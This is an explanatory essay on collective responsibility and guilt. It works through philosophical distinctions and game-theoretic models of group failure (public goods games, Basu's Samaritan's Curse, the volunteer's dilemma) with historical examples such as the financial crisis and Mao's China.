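# Collective Failure and Collective Guilt: How a Society Can Be Responsible Without Everyone in It Being Guilty

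## What collective failure and collective guilt mean

Collective responsibility is responsibility that people ascribe to a group as a whole, such as a nation for a war or a company for a poisoned river, and not only to its individual members. Collective guilt is the stronger and more disputed idea that a whole group has culpably done wrong, or that people are guilty because they belong to it. Early in the twentieth century the sociologist Max Weber rejected collective responsibility, arguing that groups cannot think or form intentions, and in 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called it "barbarous". Replies to these objections make up much of the literature surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005).

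Suppose a country starts a war and loses it. A dozen ministers and generals give the orders, and some thousands of soldiers and officials carry out the worst of them. Almost everybody else goes along. They pay their taxes, work in the arms factories, attend parades, or stay at home and keep quiet. By the end, their cities are rubble and many of their sons are dead. It seems wrong to say that nobody is responsible for the ruin, since people caused the war. Blaming only the dozen who gave the orders seems incomplete, because a dozen people cannot fight a war. But saying that everyone is guilty puts a baker who kept quiet in the same category as a general who had villages burnt.

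### A proposal from 2011

On 23 March 2011 the author of a blog named New Polis proposed a way between these answers, in *Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt* (2011). It is a modest document, about a thousand words long and without references, and it opens with the guess that the ideas are not new and that some philosopher must have grappled with them already. (The guess was sound. The Stanford entry had been online for more than five years.)

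The proposal defines a collective failure as an outcome that leaves all or most members of a group worse off, that outside causes do not wholly explain, and to which each member made a necessary but insufficient contribution. Holding a group responsible for such a failure means pressing it to develop practices that will make the outcome less likely in future. The word "guilty" should apply only to the people we actually punish.

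These raise the same problem for a familiar test of responsibility. Most people, and most ethical theories, hold a person responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. The New Polis author doubts that we ever really know this about anyone, but grants that we can sometimes imagine it, and suggests that the test may be useful because it changes people's incentives. The test is harder to apply to groups, because many of the things one person might have done instead, such as holding a general strike, were possible only if others had also acted differently. So the author asks what we are trying to achieve when we call a group responsible, and answers that we are trying to influence what its members do in the future. Social norms work only when most members adopt them, and a shared sense of responsibility may lead enough of them to do so.

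The author thinks guilt serves a different purpose and is poorly suited to many social problems. Once we have named the guilty, everyone else assumes they bear no responsibility, and once the guilty have served their sentences or paid compensation, the matter seems closed. Many social problems can't be assigned to particular people or settled so neatly. Another reason, which the author admits is partly rhetorical, is that people recoil from talk of collective guilt, "and probably rightly so". The author ends the post by trying out this vocabulary on Japan's wartime atrocities and promising to say more later.

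### One accident and six words

Much of the argument over such proposals depends on the meanings of words that people use almost interchangeably. A small accident shows how they differ. A courier driving her firm's van knocks over a garden wall.

If a driver hits a wall on a wet road and the wall falls, she caused it to fall, but the rain helped, so the rain is also responsible in a thin sense. A 2011 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarizing the philosopher Nicole Vincent's work, calls this causal responsibility, the sense in which a storm is responsible for a flood or a drought for a famine. Even if this use of the word is only a metaphor, it matters because we usually need to know who or what caused something before we can settle anything else about it.

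Whether the courier is to blame for the accident depends on how it happened. She is at fault if she was reading a message on her phone, but not if the brakes failed a day after a mechanic had passed them. Blame also requires that the driver had certain capacities at the time, which she would have lacked if she had a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel.

Liability means being open to a cost, such as paying for the wall, with or without fault. Here the firm or its insurer will probably have to pay, though no director was anywhere near the van. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lays out the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's classification of such arrangements, which counts cases where one party answers for another's fault as vicarious liability. Parents who must pay for what their young children break are in the same position.

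To be guilty is to have culpably done wrong. Guilt is closely related to blame, and some philosophers treat the two as one topic. Margaret Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, treats guilt as a moral condition and blame as what others may direct at a person who is in it. So the courier with the phone is guilty even if nobody saw her and no court ever hears of the wall. A court's verdict is also distinct from guilt, since courts acquit some guilty people and convict some innocent ones. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1987) held in *Collective Responsibility* that a person can be liable for things he has not done but cannot be guilty of them, because guilt is strictly personal and refers to an act.

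It also matters what somebody is guilty of. Feinberg imagined many people driving home drunk, one of whom has an accident. Only that driver is guilty of the injury, but he is not necessarily more guilty, or more at fault, than those who got home safely. Likewise, if a second courier was reading her phone in the next street and hit nothing, only the first is guilty of the harm, but the first is not necessarily more at fault.

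Feeling guilty is different from being guilty. The courier whose brakes failed may lie awake over the wall, and would certainly do so if there had been a child behind it. Bernard Williams gave a famous example of this kind, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Philosophers disagree about what to call the feeling. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* holds that guilt attaches to faulty conduct, and that the blameless driver has reason to feel "agent-regret" instead, which is regret for what he has done together with the recognition that he was not at fault. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* holds that people in his position feel guilt itself. *Feeling Responsible* is about people who feel implicated in a harm because of their tie to whoever did it, as the courier's father might, though he was at home at the time. Someone who is at fault, like the courier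 who was reading her phone, may feel nothing at all.

Last, somebody may punish her, with a fine or the loss of her job. Punishment can miss the guilty, and it can fall on people who did nothing. If the firm cannot find out which of its drivers hit the wall and docks every driver's pay, that is collective punishment, a penalty on a whole group for what some of its members did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the United States Navy, where it is not uncommon for a ship's whole enlisted crew to lose shore leave over the misconduct of several shipmates. In the usage that the New Polis article recommends, the courier is called "guilty" only when somebody punishes her.

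All six words concern the wall that has already fallen. Forward-looking responsibility is the task of repairing a harm or preventing its return, whether or not one is to blame for it. It includes keeping the next van from hitting the next wall. If the residents' parked cars hide the bend from drivers, the residents may be responsible for clearing it, even though they did nothing wrong by parking there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about collective responsibility mean the backward-looking kind, which involves blame. The New Polis post uses the term in the forward-looking sense. A reader who misses this difference will see disagreement between the blog and the journals where there is none.

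### Groups and their members

In a more detailed version of the accident, the firm's timetable allows less time for each delivery than any careful driver needs, and the street's residents have parked on both sides of the bend. The firm and the residents both helped cause the wall to fall, but they are very different kinds of group.

If we hold the firm itself to account for its timetable, that is collective responsibility. If we hold to account the three managers who signed it, each for his own signature, that is shared responsibility, which individuals hold. We may want to do both, but statements about the firm do not simply translate into statements about its staff. The philosopher Peter French pointed out that some things can be true only of groups. A team can lose a football match or disband, for example, but a single player cannot. David Cooper added that a club remains the same club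 while its members come and go, so blaming the club cannot be shorthand for blaming a fixed list of people.

Gilbert points out that "we are to blame" implies neither that I am to blame nor that I am innocent. Whether each member is to blame depends on their own part in what happened. One of the managers may have argued against the timetable for months and signed only when outvoted, while another may have invented it.

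The residents have no timetable and no managers. French called a group like theirs an aggregate, "merely a collection of people", and a group like the firm a conglomerate, an organisation whose identity is more than that of the people in it at any one time. He said conglomerates have three features: procedures for choosing a course of action, standards of conduct that they enforce on their members, and defined roles that give people certain powers. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, instead call a group an agent if it has something like beliefs and aims and can reason from them to action. States and companies are group agents. Bystanders at an accident and members of a generation are unorganised groups, meaning that they have no shared procedure for making decisions.

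On the usual view, this difference decides who is responsible. An organisation can be responsible as a whole, while in an unorganised group each member is responsible for his or her own part. Critics who follow Lewis deny that even a company can be at fault, because they hold that only individuals make moral choices. By contrast, Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers who stand by while someone is beaten may be to blame, as a group, for failing to organise themselves. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Collective blameworthiness and the groups perspective*, also look for conditions under which an unorganised group can be blameworthy as a group. Larry May has described an intermediate type, the "putative group", a loose collection of people with enough potential leadership and solidarity to organise if they chose.

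The ruined country contains both kinds of group. Its state is a group agent, which can sign a surrender and pay reparations forty years later through officials who were not born when the war began. The generation that lived through the war cannot sign anything as a group. The country's name can refer to either, and people who say that the country is responsible seldom say which they mean.

### What the wrong word costs

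Calling everyone guilty is unfair to people who did nothing wrong, and it can help the guilty escape blame. Arendt wrote, "Where all are guilty, nobody is." She observed that in Germany after 1945 the cry "We are all guilty" sounded noble but did much to excuse the people who really were.

In September 2026 the sociologist Konstantin Gaaze set off a furious argument among Russians when he said of the invasion of Ukraine, "Citizenship in an aggressor country makes you an international criminal." Meduza's *Can all Russians be held responsible for the war in Ukraine* answers him from the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Under it, only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression, and nobody becomes a criminal by holding a passport. That refutes Gaaze's remark, but Meduza introduces it as a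 claim about "collective responsibility", and the journalist Mark Krutov, in *"A Moral Verdict". New disputes about collective guilt*, written in Russian for Radio Liberty, describes the same quarrel as one over "collective guilt" or "collective punishment" for Russians who stayed in the country. These are three different accusations, and refuting the criminal one doesn't settle what, if anything, Russian citizens now ought to do.

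People who see no responsibility among themselves have little reason to change how they live together. *Only 6% of Russians blame Moscow for devastation in Ukraine*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, reports at second hand a poll that the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, presented two months after Gaaze's remark. Six per cent of respondents thought that Russia should bear responsibility for the casualties and destruction, while 65 per cent named the United States and NATO. Asked about people like themselves, 11 per cent felt responsible, 25 per cent felt so to some extent and 57 per cent did not. Polls from a country that prosecutes critics of its war should be read with caution. A respondent who takes "responsible" to mean "guilty" may also say no and still think that Russians have something to put right.

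Peacetime failures raise the same difficulty. In January 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its findings on the crisis of 2007 and 2008. It wanted both to identify who was responsible and to help people understand how the country could have avoided the crisis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*, the commission's majority concluded that so large a crisis could not be the work of "a few bad actors", yet assigned "special responsibility" to particular people and organisations. Among the firms it cited was the mortgage lender Ameriquest, a group agent that had already agreed to a $325 million settlement in 2006. "As a nation, we must also accept responsibility," the commissioners wrote, adding that Americans had gone along collectively but not unanimously. IndustryWeek's *U.S. to Blame for Financial Crisis* quotes this sentence,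 but it opens by saying that the nation "must accept blame" and soon describes the public as "also at fault".

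## Who must be worse off for a failure to be collective

Most Americans lost something in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, whether a job, a house or part of a pension, but not everyone did. The hedge-fund manager John Paulson had bet against subprime mortgages, and his firm made about $15 billion in 2007. Under the New Polis definition, the crisis can still be a collective failure despite his profit. Leaving aside what each member contributed, it is enough that all or most members of the group end up worse off and that outside causes do not wholly explain why.

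### Most members, or all of them

*Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt* tentatively suggests, in a parenthesis, calling such an outcome a "Pareto decline". In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A Pareto decline would make at least one person worse off and nobody better off, but it need not harm most members. If a town council takes away one shopkeeper's licence and nobody else is affected, that is a Pareto decline but hardly a failure of the town. The financial crisis, on the other hand, was not a Pareto decline, because Paulson gained by it.

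"Most" is a better choice than "all". Almost every large disaster makes somebody rich, and the concept would be useless if one arms dealer's profits could rule out a collective failure. But counting how many people are worse off ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a reform costs sixty people a pound a year each and gives each of the other forty a thousand pounds. Most members are worse off, but it would be strange to call the reform a failure. The definition probably needs a word like "substantially" or a requirement that the losses outweigh the gains, and it has neither.

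### Worse off than what?

People can be worse off than they were before, or worse off than they would have been if the group had acted differently. A public goods game, a standard tool of experimental economics, shows the difference. Five people each start with 10 tokens and decide, without knowing what the others will do, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who put in nothing.

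Each token a player puts in becomes three, but the other four players get most of that, and she gets back only three-fifths of a token. So she does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. The table shows what each player ends up with if everyone puts in all 10 tokens and if everyone puts in none.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – |
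| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A lone defector gets 34 tokens, more than the 30 each player gets when all five cooperate. If all five defect for that reason, each finishes with the 10 tokens they started with. Nobody is worse off than before, but the group has passed up 100 tokens and so has surely failed. We can see this only by comparing the outcome with an available alternative.

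In *The Samaritan's Curse*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2020) describes a village of 100 people with two ponds, where everyone throws garbage into the nearer one. The fish in a pond die if two or more people dump garbage in it. Half the village uses each pond, so there are no fish, and no villager can change this by switching ponds. If everybody used the same pond, the other would be full of fish, though the villagers may never have had fish before.

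Comparing a society with its past can also suggest a failure where there was none. A town that spends its savings on a flood wall and keeps the river out is poorer than it was a year ago, but it has not failed.

Not every available alternative should count, though. When all five players contribute, they have 150 tokens between them, or 30 each. Three of them could then rob the other two and have 50 each. Most members are therefore worse off than they would be after a robbery, so on a literal reading honest sharing is a collective failure. Counting only alternatives that are better for everybody would fix this, but then one person's gain, such as Paulson's profit, would again rule out a collective failure. It seems better to count alternatives that are better for most members and wrong nobody. This test requires a moral judgement as well as a tally of gains and losses, and it is hard to see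 how to avoid one.

### Aims that defeat themselves

The British philosopher Derek Parfit analysed the general pattern behind the token game in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a theory about what people should aim at "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each of them will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if none of them had followed it. Following a theory successfully means doing whichever available act best achieves those aims. The theory that each person should pursue his or her own interest is self-defeating in this sense for the five players, who get 10 each if they all follow it and 30 each if none of them do.

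Parfit thought that true cases of this kind were rare between two people, who can usually influence each other, but extremely common in large groups. Each commuter goes faster by driving, but if all of them drive, each goes slower than if all had taken the bus. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman can do better by trying to catch more, but all of them do worse if they all try. Parfit compares how people fare with how they would have fared if they had all acted differently, not with how they fared before. His condition is also stricter than the blog's, because everyone has to do worse, not just most people.

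None of these people need have made a mistake. Parfit imagines an argument between a selfish group and a cooperative one. The cooperators point out that they are better off. The selfish reply that each cooperator is still passing up something that would be better for him, and is just lucky that the others in his group cooperate. Parfit grants both points: "We do better, but each does worse." He does not think this refutes the self-interest theory, which is about what it is rational for one person to do. But he argues that if self-interested people had to choose a code to teach in schools, they would choose some version of morality. A group can therefore fail even though every member has done what was best for himself given what the others did, which makes it hard to find anyone to blame.

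People can fail collectively without being selfish. Parfit describes two strangers who cannot communicate. Each has four children, all in mortal danger, and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, two children live when six could have. This happens because the parents have different aims. Theories that give everyone the same aim, such as saving as many children as possible, cannot be self-defeating in this way.

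Parfit's remedy for parents is that each should contribute to a common good if enough others will, where "enough" is the smallest number at which the contributors' children do better than if nobody had contributed. In the token game, where the players themselves take the place of the children, that number is two, because two contributors end up with 12 each. In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020), Matthew Hammerton defends this remedy against the complaint that it is ad hoc. He also notes that several critics think it unnecessary, because ordinary morality already contains rules that prevent such cases, and that Parfit conceded a significant point to them.

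### The drought and the reservoirs

A loss can be a collective failure even when it has an outside cause. Suppose a drought destroys half of a valley's harvest, but the farmers would have lost only a fifth if they had not let their reservoirs fill with silt for years. The valley's failure is the difference, three-tenths of the harvest, because the farmers could have prevented that part of the loss. Measuring the failure against last year's harvest would also count the fifth they would have lost anyway.

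Once we use that baseline, the condition about outside causes is almost redundant. If the reservoirs had been clear and the valley had still lost its fifth, no available alternative would have left anyone better off, so there would have been no loss of the relevant kind. Only someone who measures loss from the year before needs a separate condition to exclude bad luck. The condition is also very weak, because few disasters have only outside causes. Even an earthquake kills fewer people where builders have followed a good code. Asking how large the failure was is usually more informative than asking whether there was one.

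Whether a cause is outside a group depends on where we draw the group's boundary. If a ministry in the capital owns the reservoirs and has stopped paying for dredging, its neglect is an outside cause for the farmers but an inside one for the country.

### Mao's China

The New Polis article suggests that if Mao's policies caused suffering among all Chinese people, we might call this a collective failure of the political class, or perhaps the educated class, rather than of all Chinese people. It is plausible that a failure can affect people outside the group that fails. But on the article's own definition, the group that fails must itself be worse off, and it is not obvious that the political class was.

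Whether China's political class was worse off depends on the years. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, most of them peasants, while the state gave priority to the cities' grain rations. If the political class failed then, other people bore most of the harm. In the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Mao turned on the party. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in detention in 1969, and Red Guards beat and humiliated officials and teachers across the country. Much of the political class lost a great deal, and so did the educated. We could say that the political class ended up worse off over the whole period, but it would be odd if the famine became a failure of the officials who had caused it only when Mao purged them.

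If the group is the whole nation, the loss condition is easy to meet, but the starving peasants are then among those who failed, and it is much harder to say what each of them contributed. Whether the group is worse off also depends on the baseline. Life expectancy in China was far higher when Mao died in 1976 than it had been in 1949, so most Chinese might count as better off in a before-and-after comparison. If we instead ask how they would have fared under other policies open to the government, the famine still counts as a loss.

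### Wrongs that pay

Sometimes the members of a group gain from the harm they cause. Slave owners lived off the people they enslaved, and colonial rulers took land, labour and taxes from the people they ruled. If the members gain and only outsiders suffer, the harm is not a collective failure on this definition, however many members took part.

Including the victims in the group does not solve the problem. Slaves made up about nine in ten people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, just before the revolution of 1791, and about one in eight in the United States in 1860. If we count everybody, most people in Saint-Domingue were worse off because of slavery, so slavery there meets the loss condition, while in the United States it may not. The verdict should not depend on such proportions, and the slaves should not be counted among those who failed. A defender of the definition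 could reply that slavery also harmed free people, for instance by holding down the wages of poor whites. That may be true, but such harm was not the main thing wrong with slavery.

Pareto's comparison also fails to pick out exploitation. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) observes that a society that mercilessly exploits one group may well be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Ending the exploitation would make the exploiters worse off.

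The philosopher Victor Abundez-Guerra (2023), in *Collective Responsibility for Oppression*, argues that privileged groups are responsible for oppression because they always receive "Blood Money Benefits" under it, even when they are unorganised. These are benefits that people receive through their membership of a group at the expense of others. One of his examples is President Clinton's 1997 apology, on behalf of the American people, for the Tuskegee experiment, in which the government misled Black men with syphilis into believing they were being treated. Most Americans had lost nothing by the experiment, but Abundez-Guerra reads such official apologies as apologies for failing to address oppression. A group can fail in this sense, by falling short of what it owes to others, even while it prospers.

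Exploitation does not count as a collective failure in the New Polis post, but a group of exploiters can still be collectively responsible for it and be asked to change its ways. The post's account of collective responsibility concerns "some outcome" and does not mention loss. Its main example is Japan's atrocities, most of whose victims were foreigners.

### When good intentions hurt a bystander

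A group can also harm an outsider because its members care about him. Basu shows how with a game he calls the Samaritan's Curse. Two rich players each choose action A, B or C. Their choices also determine the income of a poor bystander, who makes no choice. In each cell of the table, the first two numbers are the dollars that players 1 and 2 receive, and the number in brackets is the bystander's income.

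| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 102, 102 (20) | 80, 120 (4) | 108, 108 (0) |
| **Player 1: B** | 120, 80 (4) | 104, 104 (6) | 80, 102 (10) |
| **Player 1: C** | 108, 108 (0) | 102, 80 (10) | 106, 106 (4) |

If the players care only about their own money, they will settle on a Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither can gain by changing her own action alone. The only such outcome is for both to choose B. Each then gets 104, while a player who switched to A would get 80 and one who switched to C would get 102. The bystander gets 6.

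A good Samaritan now points out that if both players chose A, each would give up only 2 dollars and the bystander would get 20. The players are persuaded, and each now values a dollar for the bystander as much as a dollar of their own, though neither gives any weight to the other player, who is rich. At B and B, each scores 110, made up of their own 104 plus the bystander's 6. Player 1 can raise her score to 112 by moving to C, which costs her 2 dollars and gives the bystander 4 more. This leaves player 2 with only 80 dollars and a score of 90. His best reply is to choose C as well, for 106 dollars and a score of 110. Both then stay at C, because a player who moved to A would score 108 and one who moved to B would score 90. The bystander now gets 4, less than he got when nobody cared about him.

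They cannot settle on A and A, the outcome the Samaritan hoped for, because either could score 124 instead of 122 by switching to B.

In money, the players have gained 2 dollars each and the bystander has lost 2, which looks like small-scale exploitation. Judged by what they now value, both players have ended up with less than the 122 they could have had. So this is a collective failure only if "worse off" can mean achieving one's aims less well than one could have, as in Parfit's account. That seems the better reading for people who are trying to do right, though it means that a group can fail by getting richer. Basu compares such outcomes to earthquakes and meteor hits, which we can lament but cannot blame on anybody. The comparison holds for blame, but this outcome, unlike those disasters, came entirely from the players' own choices.

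Basu argues that even if truly moral players foresaw the harm and tried to go back to acting selfishly, each would be tempted to cheat for the bystander's sake, and the other would expect it. But if both players have the same aim, such as the largest total income for everyone, the best outcome is always an equilibrium because neither can improve on it. This agrees with what Parfit found about shared aims.

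Even so, people with a shared aim may fail to coordinate on the best outcome. In another of Basu's games, ten players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10 and earn nothing unless they all pick the same one. A match pays them 100 dollars each, except that a match on 2 pays 99. The bystander gets 11 dollars if they all pick 2, nothing if they all pick 9, and 1 dollar otherwise. Basu expects selfish players to pick 2 because it stands out. If the players instead want the largest total, including the bystander's money, a match on 9 yields 1,000 dollars and a match on any other number yields 1,001. Now 9 stands out, so they pick it, and the bystander gets nothing. This result depends on a guess about what people find conspicuous, and Basu admits that only experiments could settle it.

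He tentatively proposes a law against B and C as a way out of the Samaritan's Curse. Once everyone had settled on A, he thinks, people might come to see the other actions as wrong in themselves, much as they now see smoking in an auditorium. He calls this "conferred morality", and he thinks a public declaration can sometimes have the same effect as a law, although it is not yet true when made. He doubts that a rule improvised for one odd situation would acquire that moral force.

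Basu later found that a single convert can be enough to do harm, in a game he calls Greta's Dilemma, after the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. One player chooses between farming and brick kilns, the other between coal and dairy, and the bystander is the next generation. Selfish players choose bricks and dairy, earn 101 each and leave the next generation 4. If the first player starts to count the next generation's income as his own, he switches to farming, which would give it 8 if the second player stayed in dairy. But once he farms, coal pays her a dollar more than dairy, so she moves to coal, and the next generation gets 2. This could not happen if the first player were the only one choosing, because he would already have been doing what was best for himself and would have no reason to switch to something that was also worse for the bystander.

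Sambit Mohanty and Roy (2024), in *Individual versus group morality*, apply this second game to a large population whose members meet at random in pairs and know each other's morals. When two moral players meet, the bystander ends up with 8. As the share of moral people rises from zero, the bystander's average income first falls slightly, from 4 to a low of about 3.83 when one person in six is moral. It returns to 4 when one in three is moral, then climbs towards 8.

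The paper also covers players who cannot see each other's morals. In one family of games, the bystander does best if both players choose the kind action, less well if both choose the other action, and worst if their choices differ. When players know each other's morals, having more moral players always improves the bystander's average result. When morals are private, a moral player may choose the kind action while the other player does not, which gives the bystander the worst result. More moral players can then make him worse off, but only if their concern for him is sufficiently "euphoric", the paper's term for concern in which each extra dollar he receives pleases them more than the last, and by a steeply growing amount. Such players take a risk on his behalf that he would not take himself.

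In Mohanty and Roy's worked example, a moral player's concern for the bystander grows with the cube of the bystander's income. An increase in the share of moral people then hurts the bystander only while that share is between 26.5 and 37.5 per cent. Below that range even moral players will not take the risk, and above it they meet each other often enough for more moral people to help. If concern grows with the square of his income, the range vanishes. Mohanty and Roy conclude that campaigns on behalf of the powerless would help close-knit communities and have the opposite effect in disconnected ones. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that a campaign can backfire among strangers if their concern rises steeply enough with the bystander's income and the share of moral people is in the middle range. Neither they nor Basu tested this on real players, though Basu suggests a laboratory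 experiment in which people play Greta's Dilemma twice and one of them learns about the bystander only before the second round.

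## What each member contributes

According to *Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt*, even a loss that hurts everybody is a collective failure only if each member made a necessary but insufficient contribution to it. An act is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it was enough to cause the outcome whatever the other members did. The necessity condition connects each member to the disaster, while the insufficiency condition excludes disasters that one person could have caused alone, such as a fire set by an arsonist.

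### When one volunteer would have been enough

The power fails in a block of five flats, and the electricity company will send an engineer only if a tenant rings. Having light is worth 10 to each tenant. The caller spends half an hour on hold, which reduces their payoff by 2. One call is enough for the whole block. This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985.

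If nobody rings, each tenant's silence meets the condition. It was necessary for the outage to continue, because a call from any tenant would have brought the lights back, but it was not sufficient, because any of the other four could still have rung. All five end up with nothing, although a call would have left even the caller with 8.

We can calculate the chance that nobody rings. If one tenant rings and four wait, nobody has a reason to change, but neighbours who cannot confer cannot agree on who should ring. The only equilibrium in which they all behave alike has each tenant ringing with some probability between 0 and 1. Let q be the probability that a tenant stays silent and n the number of tenants. A tenant who rings gets 8 for certain. A tenant who waits gets 10 unless the other n − 1 all wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth 10 × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.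 Ringing and waiting must be equally good, or everybody would do whichever was better. So 8 = 10 × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q^(n−1) = 0.2, the 2 a tenant gives up by ringing divided by the 10 each gains if someone rings. The chance that nobody rings is q^n, or 0.2^(n/(n−1)).

| Tenants | Chance that a given tenant rings | Chance that nobody rings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
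| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

As the block grows, the chance of failure rises towards 20 per cent. For any one tenant, the chance that all the others stay silent is always one in five. In a large block she is almost certain to stay silent too, so the chance that everyone does is only slightly lower.

Real groups do better than this, and large ones do much better. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), 648 people played the game once for money, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered and a third of the groups failed, close to the 35 per cent the theory predicts. None of the twelve groups of fifteen failed, though the theory predicts failure nearly half the time at the lower cost and almost four times in five at the higher. The four larger groups, two of 39 people and two of about a hundred,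 also all succeeded.

### When a group does worse than one person

The formula assumes that every tenant would ring if she lived alone. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, "moral" people care more about the good outcome than about the trouble of bringing it about, and everyone else never helps. Moral people are less likely to help in a group because another moral person may do so, and less likely still when they expect more moral people in it. Unless moral people are rare, this offsets any increase in their share, so the group's chance of failure stays at the level in the table. A lone person fails whenever she is not moral. With our numbers, five tenants therefore do worse than one tenant picked at random only if more than 86.6 per cent of people would ring when alone. Below that share the group does better, because it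 is more likely to include a moral person.

Campos-Mercade tested this on 378 people in Hamburg. A recipient started with nothing, and one, two or three "dictators" (the usual name for players who alone decide what others get) had 10 euros each. If at least one dictator paid 3 euros, the recipient got 5. He classed people as moral if they paid when nobody else could. He then put people into pools of six, told them how many in their pool had paid, and drew the groups from these pools.

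Moral players who decided alone paid about 85 per cent of the time, whether their pool had few moral members or mostly moral ones. When two players could pay, 69 per cent of the moral players did so in pools with few moral members, but only 52 per cent in mostly moral pools. When three could pay, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent. In a pool of six moral players, the recipient was 18 percentage points less likely to be paid when there were two dictators rather than one. In a pool with a single moral player, the recipient was 19 points more likely to be paid when there were two. The effect of adding a second dictator changed from positive to negative at about five moral players in six.

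He also looked at 80 studies of the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present. In 48 of them a group was more likely than a lone person to produce help, and in 32 it was less likely. Groups tended to do worse once more than about 80 per cent of lone people helped. Campos-Mercade points out in a footnote that this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He measures a group's shortfall by subtracting its success rate from that of lone people, so a study that happens to recruit unusually helpful lone people will also seem to show that groups do badly. His laboratory result avoids the problem because he used different decisions to classify people and to measure outcomes.

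In a companion experiment, *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (2020), a victim lost money until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Each group had one, two or four bystanders. In larger groups, each bystander waited longer and helped less often, yet victims got help sooner and more often. About 30 per cent of people never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist only of such people.

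When nobody in a block of flats rings to report a fault, each tenant's silence was necessary for the failure, whether that tenant would never have rung or was waiting for a neighbour to do it. These two kinds of silence call for different remedies, however. If nearly everyone would ring if they alone knew about the fault, the tenants should make one person responsible for ringing. If few would, they should make sure that as many people as possible know about the fault.

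### Five dike keepers and eighty votes

The condition fits the silent tenants because one good act would have saved everybody, but it fails when a single lapse is enough to cause the harm. Suppose five keepers each look after a stretch of a sea dike. All five neglect their work, and the town floods in a storm that would have broken through a gap in any one stretch. Each lapse is sufficient for the flood, but none is necessary, so each keeper can truthfully say that the town would have flooded even if he had done his job. Under the definition, the flood is therefore not a collective failure, though it seems a clear case of one.

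Suppose that a council of a hundred votes 80 to 20 to build houses on a flood plain, and that the plan needs 51 votes. No single vote for the plan was sufficient, and none was necessary, since the plan would have passed with 79. Had the vote been 51 to 49, each of the 51 votes would have been necessary. So the more united a council is in its mistake, the less its members seem to have contributed to it. A separate difficulty is that the members who voted against the plan did nothing to bring the decision about, so even the vote of 51 to 49 fails the requirement that *each* member contribute. Read literally, that requirement means that no disaster is a collective failure if even one member dissented.

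In other cases the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. When all five players keep their tokens in the public goods game, we can describe what went wrong in at least three ways.

| What went wrong | Refusals it takes | Each of the five refusals was |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody got anything from the pot | 5 | necessary, not sufficient |
| Everybody got less than 20 tokens from the pot | 2 | neither necessary nor sufficient |
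| The group earned less than it could have | 1 | sufficient, not necessary |

The players' conduct is the same in every row. Always using the most exact description of the outcome would settle who was necessary, but it would make almost anyone necessary for almost anything. Each refusal would be necessary for the pot to hold exactly nothing, each of the eighty votes for a result of exactly 80 to 20, and a boy who throws a pebble into the floodwater for the precise height that the water reaches. It also doesn't matter to the people whose houses flood whether the plan got 80 votes or 79.

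### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

A better repair is to require only that the act be necessary within a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since it needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. Those conditions were sufficient for the fire with the short-circuit, but not without it. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. The New Polis wording resembles the first half of this formula, but it requires the act to be necessary for the outcome itself.

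Any 51 of the eighty votes were enough to pass the plan, and each vote is indispensable to the sets of 51 that contain it. But Mackie adds that when we say one event caused another, we usually also imply that no sufficient set without that event was present. For each council vote, there were many such sets. Mackie discusses a prisoner hit in the heart by two firing-squad bullets at the same moment. He accepts that neither bullet meets his requirements, although the two together do. He thinks this matches our hesitation about such cases, and that we are free to adopt a rule on which each bullet caused the death.

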